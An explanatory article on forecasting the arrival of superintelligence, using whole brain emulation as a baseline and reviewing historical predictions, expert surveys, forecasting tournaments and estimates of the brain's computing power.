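# Forecasting when superintelligence will arrive: informal estimates and the brain emulation baseline

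## What a date for superintelligence has to specify

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect far more capable than any human being. Since the 1950s, computer scientists, philosophers and journalists have published dates for the arrival of machine intelligence, often without giving inputs that a reader could check. One proposed remedy is to ask the narrower question of when engineers could copy a human brain in software. They would need computers fast enough to run the copy, a way to image an entire brain in microscopic detail, and enough neuroscience to turn the images into a working model. Some of these requirements, computing power above all, follow measured trends.

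In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) described brain emulation as a well-defined goal, possibly achievable with extrapolations of the technology of the time. They contrasted it with artificial intelligence, where nobody then had a clear measure of how much progress was still needed. A forecast for brain emulation can therefore serve as a baseline for comparing other forecasts. Its value, like that of any other forecast, depends on which of its inputs are measured and which are guessed.

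### What would have to arrive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from social skills and general wisdom to creative work in science. It could be a single computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. The definition excludes a program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else. It also excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are not intellects, and which do worse than a single person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation in real time.

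"Much smarter" and "practically every" don't specify a threshold, so two forecasters who share the definition could still disagree about whether superintelligence has arrived. This problem is common in the literature. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) describe a prediction that an AI "Omega point" would occur in 2040, and found that only a careful reading would determine what counted as an Omega point.

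Human-level AI, a machine that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, is a lower bar than superintelligence. Forecasts of when it will arrive can differ by decades depending on how it is described, even when the descriptions sound nearly equivalent. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that polls machine learning researchers, asked about two versions. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* reports that the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 of machines that outperform humans at all tasks, but a 50% chance only by 2116 of machines that outperform them in all occupations.

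A brain emulation is a running software copy of a particular brain's wiring and dynamics, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. A brain simulation is any computer model of brain activity, faithful or not. For Sandberg and Bostrom, an emulation reproduces the internal workings that generate the behaviour, at some chosen level of detail, while a simulation may match the outward results by other means. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions well, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. An emulation of the diarist would either retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

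The distinction matters when reading the news, because a large simulation is easy to mistake for a faithful one. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have run simulations approaching its scale on large clusters of processors, but with simplified biology and without a human wiring map to build on.

Even the word "emulation" covers several possible events. Sandberg and Bostrom describe successive levels of achievement, starting with an inventory of the brain's parts and a complete scan. The next levels are a model that produces generic brain activity, such as sleep or wakefulness, then a model with the full range of human behaviour and learning, and then a copy recognisably closer to one individual's brain than to any other. The model with the full range of human behaviour might be enough for a forecaster interested only in machine intelligence,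 but bringing back a particular person requires the individual copy, which would presumably come later. The date also depends on the required speed, since a slow copy could be finished earlier than one that runs in real time.

None of these events is yet the arrival of superintelligence. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that an uploaded brain would start out functionally identical to the original, so a copy of an ordinary person would be no smarter than that person. On a faster computer it would become what he called a weak superintelligence, with roughly human abilities but much greater speed, and it is debatable whether that counts as "much smarter". A forecast based on brain emulation must therefore also estimate the lag between the first copy and an intellect that meets the definition. Bostrom expected the lag after any form of human-level AI to be short, because such machines could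 help design their successors and could copy skills from one another without repeating the training.

### Quantities and probabilities

Forecasters usually express computing power in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point operation is a basic step of arithmetic, like multiplying two numbers. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple model neurons takes about 10^14 FLOP/s, or a hundred trillion operations per second.

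Estimates of the human brain's computing power vary widely. The range Bostrom gave in 1998, from 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second, spans three orders of magnitude, or a factor of a thousand. If the computing power of hardware keeps doubling every 18 months, it grows tenfold in about 3.3 doublings, or five years, so a thousandfold disagreement about the brain changes the date when the hardware arrives by only about 15 years.

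The doubling is usually called Moore's law, a name with two senses. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. Bostrom proposed using the name instead for exponential growth in the computing power that a dollar buys after inflation, because density matters to a project only insofar as it affects how much computation the budget can buy. Most forecasts of machine intelligence use his definition. Measures that once rose together can stop doing so. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pointed out in 2013 that the rise in single-processor speed had broken down in 2004, while computations per dollar had kept growing. A forecast that cites Moore's law is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which quantity it extends.

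A year also means little without a probability. Bostrom's 1998 paper set out the case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century, which readers could easily have taken as his expectation. In 2008 he explained that one could also make a case against it, and that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

The standard way to avoid this confusion is to give a spread of dates. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, and the 25th percentile is the year by which they think it has a 25% chance. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) gives a median of 2064 for the first brain emulation, a 25th percentile of 2053 and a 75th percentile of 2080. These dates assume that emulation will eventually arrive, a condition that is easy to omit when quoting them.

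### The last prerequisite and the fastest route

A route to superintelligence has prerequisites, and it is complete only when the last of them is in place. Fast computers are no use to an emulation project that has no scan to run on them. In the words of Epoch AI, a research institute that reviewed the main forecasts in 2022, brain emulation "arrives whenever the last key ingredient arrives". The date for a route is the latest of its prerequisite dates, plus any lag. Several routes may be under way at once, though, and the first superintelligence needs only one of them to succeed. Its date is the earliest of the route dates:

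Route date = maximum (prerequisite dates) + lag

Date of first superintelligence = minimum (route dates)

A small example shows how the two rules interact. Every year in it is invented.

| Route | Invented prerequisite dates | Last prerequisite | Invented lag | Superintelligence by this route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | Computing 2045, scanning 2060, neuroscience 2070 | 2070 | 5 years | 2075 |
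| Machine learning | Computing 2040, training methods 2055 | 2055 | 3 years | 2058 |

In this example, machine learning produces the first superintelligence in 2058. If the computing for emulation were ready in 2035 instead of 2045, that date would not change, because the emulation project would still be waiting for neuroscience. If the neuroscience were ready early, in 2050, scanning would become the last prerequisite and emulation would be finished in 2065, still seven years after machine learning. Emulation would set the date only if machine learning stalled. A major advance in brain science or hardware can therefore leave the forecast unchanged, which much of the excitement over such breakthroughs overlooks.

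The same rules apply to probabilities, but their effect is less obvious. If a route has three independent prerequisites, each with a 50% chance of being ready by 2060, the chance that all three are ready by then is one half cubed, or 12.5%. The median date for the route is therefore later than 2060, even though the median for each prerequisite is 2060. Competing routes make the overall median earlier. If two independent routes each have a 50% chance of succeeding by 2060, the chance that at least one succeeds by then is 75%.

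That arithmetic assumes the three prerequisites are independent, which they rarely are. If they always succeeded or failed together, the chance for the route would stay at 50%. Real cases lie between full independence and perfect correlation. Sandberg's model counts the time needed for scanning and for neuroscience from the same randomly chosen year, and he suggested that a better version might let progress in each speed up the other. Dates for the separate parts don't determine a date for the whole unless the forecaster also says how the parts are related.

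### Where dates come from, and how to check them

Published dates come from four sources: personal guesses, surveys, extrapolated trends and component models.

A personal guess about when superintelligence will arrive rests on one person's judgement, however well informed. In a 2009 conversation quoted by MIRI, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said it was fairly obvious that superintelligence would come within one to ten decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed that the laws of physics allow it but thought a few thousand years was more reasonable. They had no shared figure to argue about. More recently, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* described human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away", a phrase that doesn't specify a computing requirement or scanning speed.

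A survey aggregate combines many such judgements, usually by taking the median. This can cancel out individual quirks but not an error that most respondents share, and the aggregate does not show the reasons behind their answers.

Trend extrapolation extends a measured curve to the level at which the event should occur. Its one famous success in AI is computer chess, which had improved steadily for two decades by 1989. Forecasters who extended that trend arrived almost exactly at 1997, the year a program beat the world champion. But chess strength is measured on a single scale, and the champion's position on it is known. For AI in general, MIRI pointed out that a forecaster needs a measure that improves predictably and has some level that reliably implies the arrival of the machine being forecast. Computing power per dollar improves steadily, but nobody has shown that a given amount of it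 is enough for superintelligence.

A component model splits a route to superintelligence into prerequisites, estimates when each will be met, and combines these estimates to forecast when the last one will be met. Sandberg's model is the main example for brain emulation. The forecasting methods overlap, since CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes expert judgement as the fallback wherever data run short, and component models use it in this way too.

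For any of these dates, a reader can ask whether the forecaster has stated the inputs, whether a measurement supports each one, and which observation would change the date. Sandberg and Bostrom set a similar standard for brain emulation, which they worried invited "handwaving" because it existed only in theory. They took up a proposal by the writer Nick Szabo that designers of untested technology should list their unproven assumptions, together with experiments that would reduce the doubt.

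Sandberg's model shows why a single verdict on a forecast is not enough, because some of its inputs are better supported than others. He stated every input. He fitted one of the most important, his curve of future computing power, to historical data. But he had no measurements to support his assumption that serious work on scanning whole brains would begin within the following 30 years, and he conceded that the model largely combines "the author's own guesses". Stating those guesses is still useful because it lets readers check them later. If no such scanning effort has begun by 2044, that assumption will have failed, and the date will have to move later.

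Surveys do worse at specifying which observations would change the forecast. The median for machines that outperform people at all tasks moved from 2059 in AI Impacts' 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. Readers can't tell from the two medians what changed the respondents' minds, or which event would change them back. The weak point of an extrapolated trend is usually the level at which superintelligence should appear, because no data supports that level, even though plenty supports the curve.

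A date that answers none of the three questions can't be checked, but that doesn't make it false. Armstrong and Sotala try to reduce every prediction to a form that evidence could refute, but they say they don't regard the others as meaningless. They prefer testable predictions because people with opposite opinions can eventually agree about them. David Levy's 1989 chess survey shows the problem with uncheckable dates. He asked participants at the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human champion. Of the 43 answers that MIRI lists, 13 were too early, 28 were too late, one was "never", and one was 1997, the correct year. The list gave only bare years, so nobody had a reason to choose the correct answer over the other 42.

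## Informal predictions and expert surveys

Most of the famous dates for machine intelligence are informal predictions, which lack either stated inputs or a calculation that others could repeat. Writers usually cite them to show how wrong experts can be. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original texts while studying past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He found that optimism did peak between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate the best-known predictions from those years.

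### What the pioneers predicted

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind, though the sentence looks like a forecast of it when read alone. Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving certain problems that follow no set procedure, and serving customers face to face. People can have a comparative advantage even in a job that a machine could do, if the machine is worth more doing something else, so Simon was describing an economy that still employed people. His prediction was wrong even on this milder reading, since machines in 1980 could not do most human work at any price. In a 1957 talk, Simon had also predicted that a computer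 would be world chess champion within ten years, but a program beat the champion thirty years after that deadline.

The mathematician I. J. Good forecast something much closer to superintelligence. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century. His estimated dates varied. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, a range of about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1970 his guess was about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

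Good supported the 1962 date with an argument. He proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the cost, engineers could then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for slightly more money a baby Newton, which they would educate and ask to design a better machine. He estimated the cost at $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. The order of the steps is plausible, but Good didn't say when the lizard-level machine would arrive or how to recognise it, so nobody in 1970 could have told whether the plan was on schedule.

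Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". The word "may" makes this almost impossible to refute. He was firmer in 1967, when he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. The most notorious prediction attributed to him comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Another researcher, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, complained of quotations that were imaginary or completely out of context, and the article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later claimed that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy's estimate of four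 to four hundred years, but the earliest evidence Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing it dates from 1981. The *Life* quotation is too doubtful to use as evidence of how well or badly anyone forecast.

Two beliefs seem to have contributed to the confidence of those years. Many of the first AI researchers thought that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human intelligence, and many also expected to find out within years how people think. The program that won at chess in 1997 counted against the first belief, because it was no use for anything like general reasoning. Both beliefs were relevant to the forecasts, but the forecasters had not said that their dates depended on either one, so they were not obliged to revise the dates when a belief looked doubtful.

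The famous quotations are also unrepresentative of the field. The vast majority of early AI publications contain no forecast, and sceptics may have had less reason to write one. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was among the more cautious. His 1963 prediction was also informal, but he identified a bottleneck: computer models of nerve nets had at most a few thousand cells, compared with some ten billion in the brain (the real figure is about 86 billion). He expected nothing spectacular from that line of research for a decade or two, unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology.

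### Vinge and Kurzweil

By the 1990s, forecasters were basing predictions on the measured growth of computing power. Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, used this trend in *The Coming Technological Singularity* to predict greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He thought it could come through AI, computer networks, links between people and machines, or biological enhancement. Enthusiasts had already been promising AI for thirty years, so he gave calendar dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

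Vinge based his estimate mainly on the steady improvement of hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had agreed that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own window. A minority thought that single neurons might compute far more than people generally believed, and that computers could be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. Vinge took this possibility seriously and wrote that if the minority was right, superintelligence might never come, and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s.

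Vinge stated an input, had data behind it, and named an observation that would count against his prediction. That test is awkward to apply because he didn't specify whether he meant single-processor speed, which stalled in 2004, or computations per dollar. The weaker part of his argument is the step from hardware to intelligence. He expected the software to involve many false starts and to arrive only after computers had substantially overtaken the brain, but he had no measurement of how long the software would take. MIRI points out that he acknowledged in a 2003 reprint that sufficient hardware might arrive before the software problem was solved. His forecast window runs through the end of 2030.

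The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil is known for predicting that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029", as quoted by Armstrong and Sotala. In a Turing test, a judge holds typed conversations and tries to tell the machine from a person. Passing would be evidence of human-level conversation, and perhaps of more, but that is still far below an intellect that outclasses the best scientists. In 2005, Kurzweil extended trends in hardware, brain scanning and neuroscience to predict a low-resolution emulation of the human brain in 2029.

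Kurzweil's method is more explicit than Good's or Minsky's. He groups biological evolution, technological development and computing under one accelerating pattern, with Moore's law as a key input. Armstrong and Sotala remark that the main evidence for the pattern is Kurzweil's own expertise. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, had volunteers assess the forecasts in Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and the results were surprisingly good. But Kurzweil's assessment of his own forecasts was very inaccurate, which made them trust his later predictions less.

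### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala looked at predictions in bulk, because single cases can't show whether people are good at forecasting AI. They started from 257 statements about the future of AI, which two researchers had collected from literature going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date, and Armstrong converted each into a single year for human-level AI. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which an author gave a 50% chance, or the median estimate from a group of experts. For phrases such as "during this century", he had to judge whether the author meant a range or a deadline. If an author had dated only superintelligence, or only some partial AI, Armstrong used that date without correction. The 95 dates therefore don't all refer to the same kind of machine, though there were few such cases and about as many fell below human level as above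 it.

Predictions of when AI will arrive vary widely, and gaps of fifty years between them are common. But many fall a similar distance ahead. By the counts in Armstrong and Sotala's paper, 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) gave a date 16 to 25 years after they were made. One popular explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem relevant, but too far away for anyone to refute it during the forecaster's current career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from their own deaths. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates came within five years of it.

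Armstrong and Sotala expected poor forecasts before they looked at the data. Research on expertise finds that people judge well when a task repeats, when the problem stays the same, and above all when they soon learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts the arrival of AI gets no such feedback. Experts also tend to do badly on problems they can't break into parts, but it is less clear that predicting AI is such a problem. A forecaster could divide the question up, build a model and publish interim predictions, and Armstrong and Sotala were surprised at how few people did.

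Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", which is progress that follows from hard work and money, from progress that requires a new idea. People can forecast grind fairly well, as project managers routinely do, but nobody knows how to forecast an insight. People who predict that AI will follow once computers are fast enough treat the whole problem as grind, usually without arguing that no new insight is needed. Armstrong and Sotala thought the brain emulation roadmap was one of the few to make that argument convincingly.

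Another of Armstrong and Sotala's findings was a mistake. They reported that 62 predictions by experts looked almost identical to 33 by non-experts, with 34% and 39% respectively in the 16-to-25-year range, and concluded that experts added nothing. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. It did have a column for how each author had arrived at the date, and exactly 62 predictions were labeled "expert authority" there. This label apparently covered experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition, and also non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. Kurzweil and Good, among others, had predictions in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column, but Armstrong and colleagues had by then repeated the claim in their 2014 paper.

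Armstrong supplied a replacement that sorts the predictions by the kind of person who made them. "AGI researchers" are people working specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with a human-like range of abilities.

| Group | Dates 10–25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
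| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

The groups clearly differ, although Armstrong warned that the data are extremely sparse. People who had built their careers on general AI expected it soonest. The table doesn't show whether they were better informed or just more hopeful, because it compares only predictions, and most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived. The old claim that experts predict no better than amateurs is no longer supported, and no other conclusion about their relative accuracy has replaced it.

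The correction leaves intact the wide disagreement, the overall cluster, the finding about life expectancy and the reasons to expect poor judgement, since none of these depends on the faulty column. But the cluster may not represent forecasters in general. Muehlhauser examined 65 predictions from a version of the same collection and found that 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews from 2011 and 2012. Contractors working with MIRI, which had ties to the futurist circle, had assembled the collection. Predictions gathered from the machine learning community might have clustered at a different number of years ahead.

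Armstrong and Sotala also argued that 15 predictions already known to have failed looked just like the rest, so recent forecasters were probably making the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* disputes the inference. A set of failed predictions leaves out long-range ones, such as a 1970 prediction that AI would arrive in 2050, because their dates haven't passed yet. If the failures resemble the full collection even with those missing, early forecasters must have differed from recent ones in how far ahead they tended to place AI. The resemblance is therefore no evidence that people still forecast the same way.

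### How survey questions move the date

A survey asks everyone in a group the same question, so it doesn't rely on whoever happened to publish a date, but someone still has to choose the group. MIRI describes several small surveys from around 2010. At a conference on human-level machine intelligence, the median year for a 50% chance was 2050, excluding five of the 35 participants, who thought it might never happen. Nineteen people interviewed by email gave 2035 for AI about as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Participants in conferences on converging technologies gave 2085 for the ability to build the functional equivalent of a human brain. MIRI believed that enthusiasts were overrepresented in all of these groups. Both this selection and the differences between the questions could have contributed to the fifty-year spread.

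The wording of a question can change the result. At a 2006 meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, the organisers asked when computers would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and 41% of respondents answered "never". Some of them may have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness, and many people reject machine consciousness on principle. MIRI suspected that far fewer would have answered "never" if asked when machines would replace people in almost all jobs.

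AI Impacts has tried to measure such effects by building them into a survey that it has run four times with researchers who publish in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the results from October 2023, when the survey had 2,778 respondents. The survey asks about timing in two formats. With fixed years, respondents give the probability that a milestone will be feasible by a stated year, such as 2040. With fixed probabilities, they give the year by which the probability reaches a stated level, such as 50%. Analysts can use answers in either format to draw a curve of probability over time for each respondent, then combine the curves.

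A consistent respondent would produce the same curve in both formats. But few people have such a curve in mind beforehand, and the years or percentages in the question can influence their answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists sensitivity to framing among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the risk that they overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

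The choice of milestone affects the estimates even more. In the 2023 survey, the 50% dates for all tasks and for all occupations were 69 years apart, although both questions asked about machines that work better and more cheaply than people.

The gap is smaller in the latest round, but it remains. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, a difference of 56 years. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every occupation. Different people answered the two questions, so individual respondents need not have contradicted themselves, but the group's two forecasts are incompatible.

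In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) asked whether the researchers surveyed in 2023 really expected to have AI that did everything better than people and then leave it mostly unused for generations. He suspected that they hadn't thought hard about it. The survey team suggested that the definitions and framing account for part of the gap between the two forecasts, but could not explain the rest. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes pooling the answers to both questions. This necessarily produces a date between the two, so the headline year depends partly on how the analyst chooses to treat the inconsistency.

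The 50% date for the tasks question was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. (The 2026 review of methods gives 2060 for the 2022 survey.) The time from each survey to its 50% date shrank from 45 years to 37, then 24, then 18. The last two figures fall in the range where Armstrong and Sotala's forecasters clustered, but the survey respondents did not keep predicting AI in about twenty years, since the wait they predicted fell by 27 years between 2016 and 2024. The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two.

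The newest figures have limits. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses (about 10%), and kept 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less in the venues from which AI Impacts takes its names. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. The researchers disagreed about timelines, and the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth, so a survey with more company staff might well have produced an earlier date than 2042. The survey answers were also about 21 months old on publication, a long time in this field.

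### Tournaments, panels and Metaculus

Some forecasting projects recruit people for their skill at prediction as well as their knowledge of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy on shorter-range questions. Participants worked in teams and wrote out their reasons. Rose Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, describes one question about the first unified system able to do four things: pass a two-hour Turing test with adversarial judges, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in at most 100 hours of play.

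The institute now also runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives new dates from this panel. Metaculus is a website where members of the public enter forecasts and can revise them at any time. Its question on "weakly general" AI sets a lower bar than its question on the first general AI system.

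| Forecast | Date of answers | What has to happen | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | December 2024 | Machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| 2022 tournament, experts | October 2022 | One system passes the four tests | 2046 |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | October 2022 | One system passes the four tests | 2060 |
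| LEAP, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this occurs before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same event and assumption | 2047 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | July 2026 | One system meets the site's easier standard | 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | July 2026 | One system meets the site's harder standard | 2032 |

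None of these years is a date for superintelligence, which would come some time later. They also aren't directly comparable with each other, and their meaning depends on the conditions attached to them. LEAP's experts gave a median 80% chance that the event would occur before 2100, and their median year of 2050 assumes that it does. If one treats the two figures as a single forecast, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), which must be after 2050.

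LEAP also asks panellists to predict what the panel will say, and the answers are easy to misread. On another question, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to judge in 2030 that the state of AI most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this figure as the probability of the scenario, then restored the original wording after criticism. The expected share and the probability can differ widely, because an expert could be certain that rapid progress would not happen and still expect 23% of colleagues to say that it had.

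The 2022 tournament shows how unstable people's answers can be even when they have spent months on the subject. Superforecasters in the tournament gave a 21% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence by 2050. In a survey afterwards, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that fully substitutes for human labour or transforms the world comparably. The experts' estimate fell from 46% by 2050 to 25% by 2070. The answers aren't fully comparable, because Bostrom might accept a weaker machine as AGI than the later definition did, and the survey had no incentives or discussion. But both groups gave roughly half the probability to a date twenty years later, even though ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, which if anything should have raised their estimates.

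Metaculus forecasters, unlike survey respondents, can update their predictions as news comes in. At the end of October 2022, the site's 50% years were 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for the stronger version. By July 2026, the weaker date was still 2028, while the stronger one had moved eight years earlier. One tournament team noted in 2022 that the stronger date had already moved 15 years earlier within a few months, as new language and image models appeared. Such updates are useful if the new models were evidence about general AI, but they may only reflect forecasters' excitement, and the site's median alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

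### The case for unexplained judgement

Some of these estimates may be more than guesswork, because experts may know things they can't put into a formula. Averaging their forecasts can capture some of that knowledge. MIRI cites work by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock, who found that an average forecast is often more accurate than the vast majority of the individual forecasts behind it.

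The earliest known survey of AI experts did fairly well. In 1972, the computer scientist Donald Michie asked 67 British and American researchers when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Some 27% answered within 20 years, 32% between 20 and 50 years, and 42% more than 50 years. Although this was supposedly the peak of hype, the most common answer was also the most cautious, and the fifty years ended in 2022 before most people would have said that any machine had reached that level. Good's 1962 forecast did worse, even though it set out a sequence of stages and a budget, so a detailed argument doesn't guarantee a better date. The comparison favors the survey, however, because "more than 50 years" covers every year from 2023 onwards, while Good had to pick one.

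It is also hard to know in advance whose argument to trust. Armstrong and colleagues looked back at the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name and its first research programme. Experts wrote the proposal, so by any reasonable standard of the time it should have been the most reliable source on how fast the work would go, but it was wildly wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who attacked the field in 1965, was largely right about the limits of its methods. If nobody can identify the good forecaster beforehand, averaging the forecasts is a sensible fallback.

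Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models generally beat judgement. Part of their evidence is that experts often do worse than a simple formula built from their own stated criteria. That research mostly concerns problems where people can check the formula against past results. There are no past results for a machine that has never existed, so a model's author has to fill the gaps with the same judgement the model was meant to replace. However, a model still makes it possible for other people to see where its author used judgement.

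Better evidence on long-range track records would help, but it is scarce. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy describes a wide search for systematic assessments of past futurists. He mainly learned how hard it is to grade futurists.

Averaging also relies on errors cancelling out, which happens only if forecasters make them independently, and AI forecasters may not. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament borrowed from one another in their written reasons. One team cited the Metaculus dates, the AI Impacts survey and a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra as grounds for expecting AI sooner. It suggested deferring to Cotra, Kurzweil and the Metaculus community because they had thought about the question for longer or had a good record. Hadshar and the institute then published the tournament's figures, which later forecasters can cite. Several medians that agree may therefore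 be much weaker evidence than the same number of independent estimates.

The tournament and Metaculus improve on the old predictions by specifying tests for whether the machine has arrived. Like the surveys, though, they don't tie the date to measurements along the way. If the predicted dates don't change, the first real checks will be the easier Metaculus question in 2028, Kurzweil's Turing test in 2029, and the end of Vinge's window in 2030.

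## How much computing power a brain emulation needs

Nobody knows how fast a computer has to be to emulate a human brain, although engineers have decades of records of computer speeds. Published estimates range from about 10^12 operations per second to 10^43 for a model that tracks every molecule, mostly because people disagree about what the model has to contain.

### Counting parts or scaling up the retina

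The simplest estimate multiplies the number of parts by how often each one is active. Bostrom did this in 1998 with round numbers, treating each bit of signal as one operation:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses per neuron × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17

Bostrom rounded the result to 10^17 operations per second. His neuron count is close to the modern figure of 86 billion, but his firing rate looks much too high. Firing rates recorded in the human cortex and hippocampus frequently average 0.5 to 4 signals per second, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Those rates would reduce his total to between 10^15 and 10^16. His figure of five bits per signal was a guess, introduced with the word "say". Bostrom suspected that his inputs were too high, but noted that tracking the exact timing of signals could raise the total tenfold.

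The answer also depends on which part of the brain is treated as the basic unit of computation. Sandberg and Bostrom collected earlier estimates, including one in which Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections and 200 calculations per second to get 2 × 10^16. Another, by Tuszynski, treated the protein units of microtubules (tiny tubes inside cells) as bits that switch within nanoseconds, and came to 10^28. The two estimates differ by about twelve orders of magnitude, although both used the same method.

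The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, rather than on a count of synapses. The retina picks out edges in an image, which robot vision programs could already do. Moravec worked out how much computing a program needs to do the retina's work, then scaled that figure up to the whole brain. His estimate was 10^14 operations per second, or 1,000 per second for each of 10^11 neurons.

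Bostrom attributed the thousandfold gap between this figure and his own to redundancy. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, and an efficient program could replace each pool with something simpler. He saw no reason to think the retina is more redundant than the cortex. If anything, he expected it to be less redundant, since evolution has presumably optimised low-level tasks like finding edges more thoroughly.

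Carlsmith's (2020) review for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gave the retina comparison little weight because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and because it is unclear how much computing would fully replicate what the retina does. Some estimates based on newer neural network models of retinal cells are higher, but Carlsmith considered them even weaker evidence. A more basic problem for emulation is that a program that does the retina's job with little computing is a substitute for the retina, so scaling it up gives the computing needed for a substitute for the brain rather than an emulation. Bostrom conceded that engineers might not learn how to replace thousand-neuron groups with modules that need less computing until after they had built a whole human-equivalent machine.

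### Eleven levels of detail

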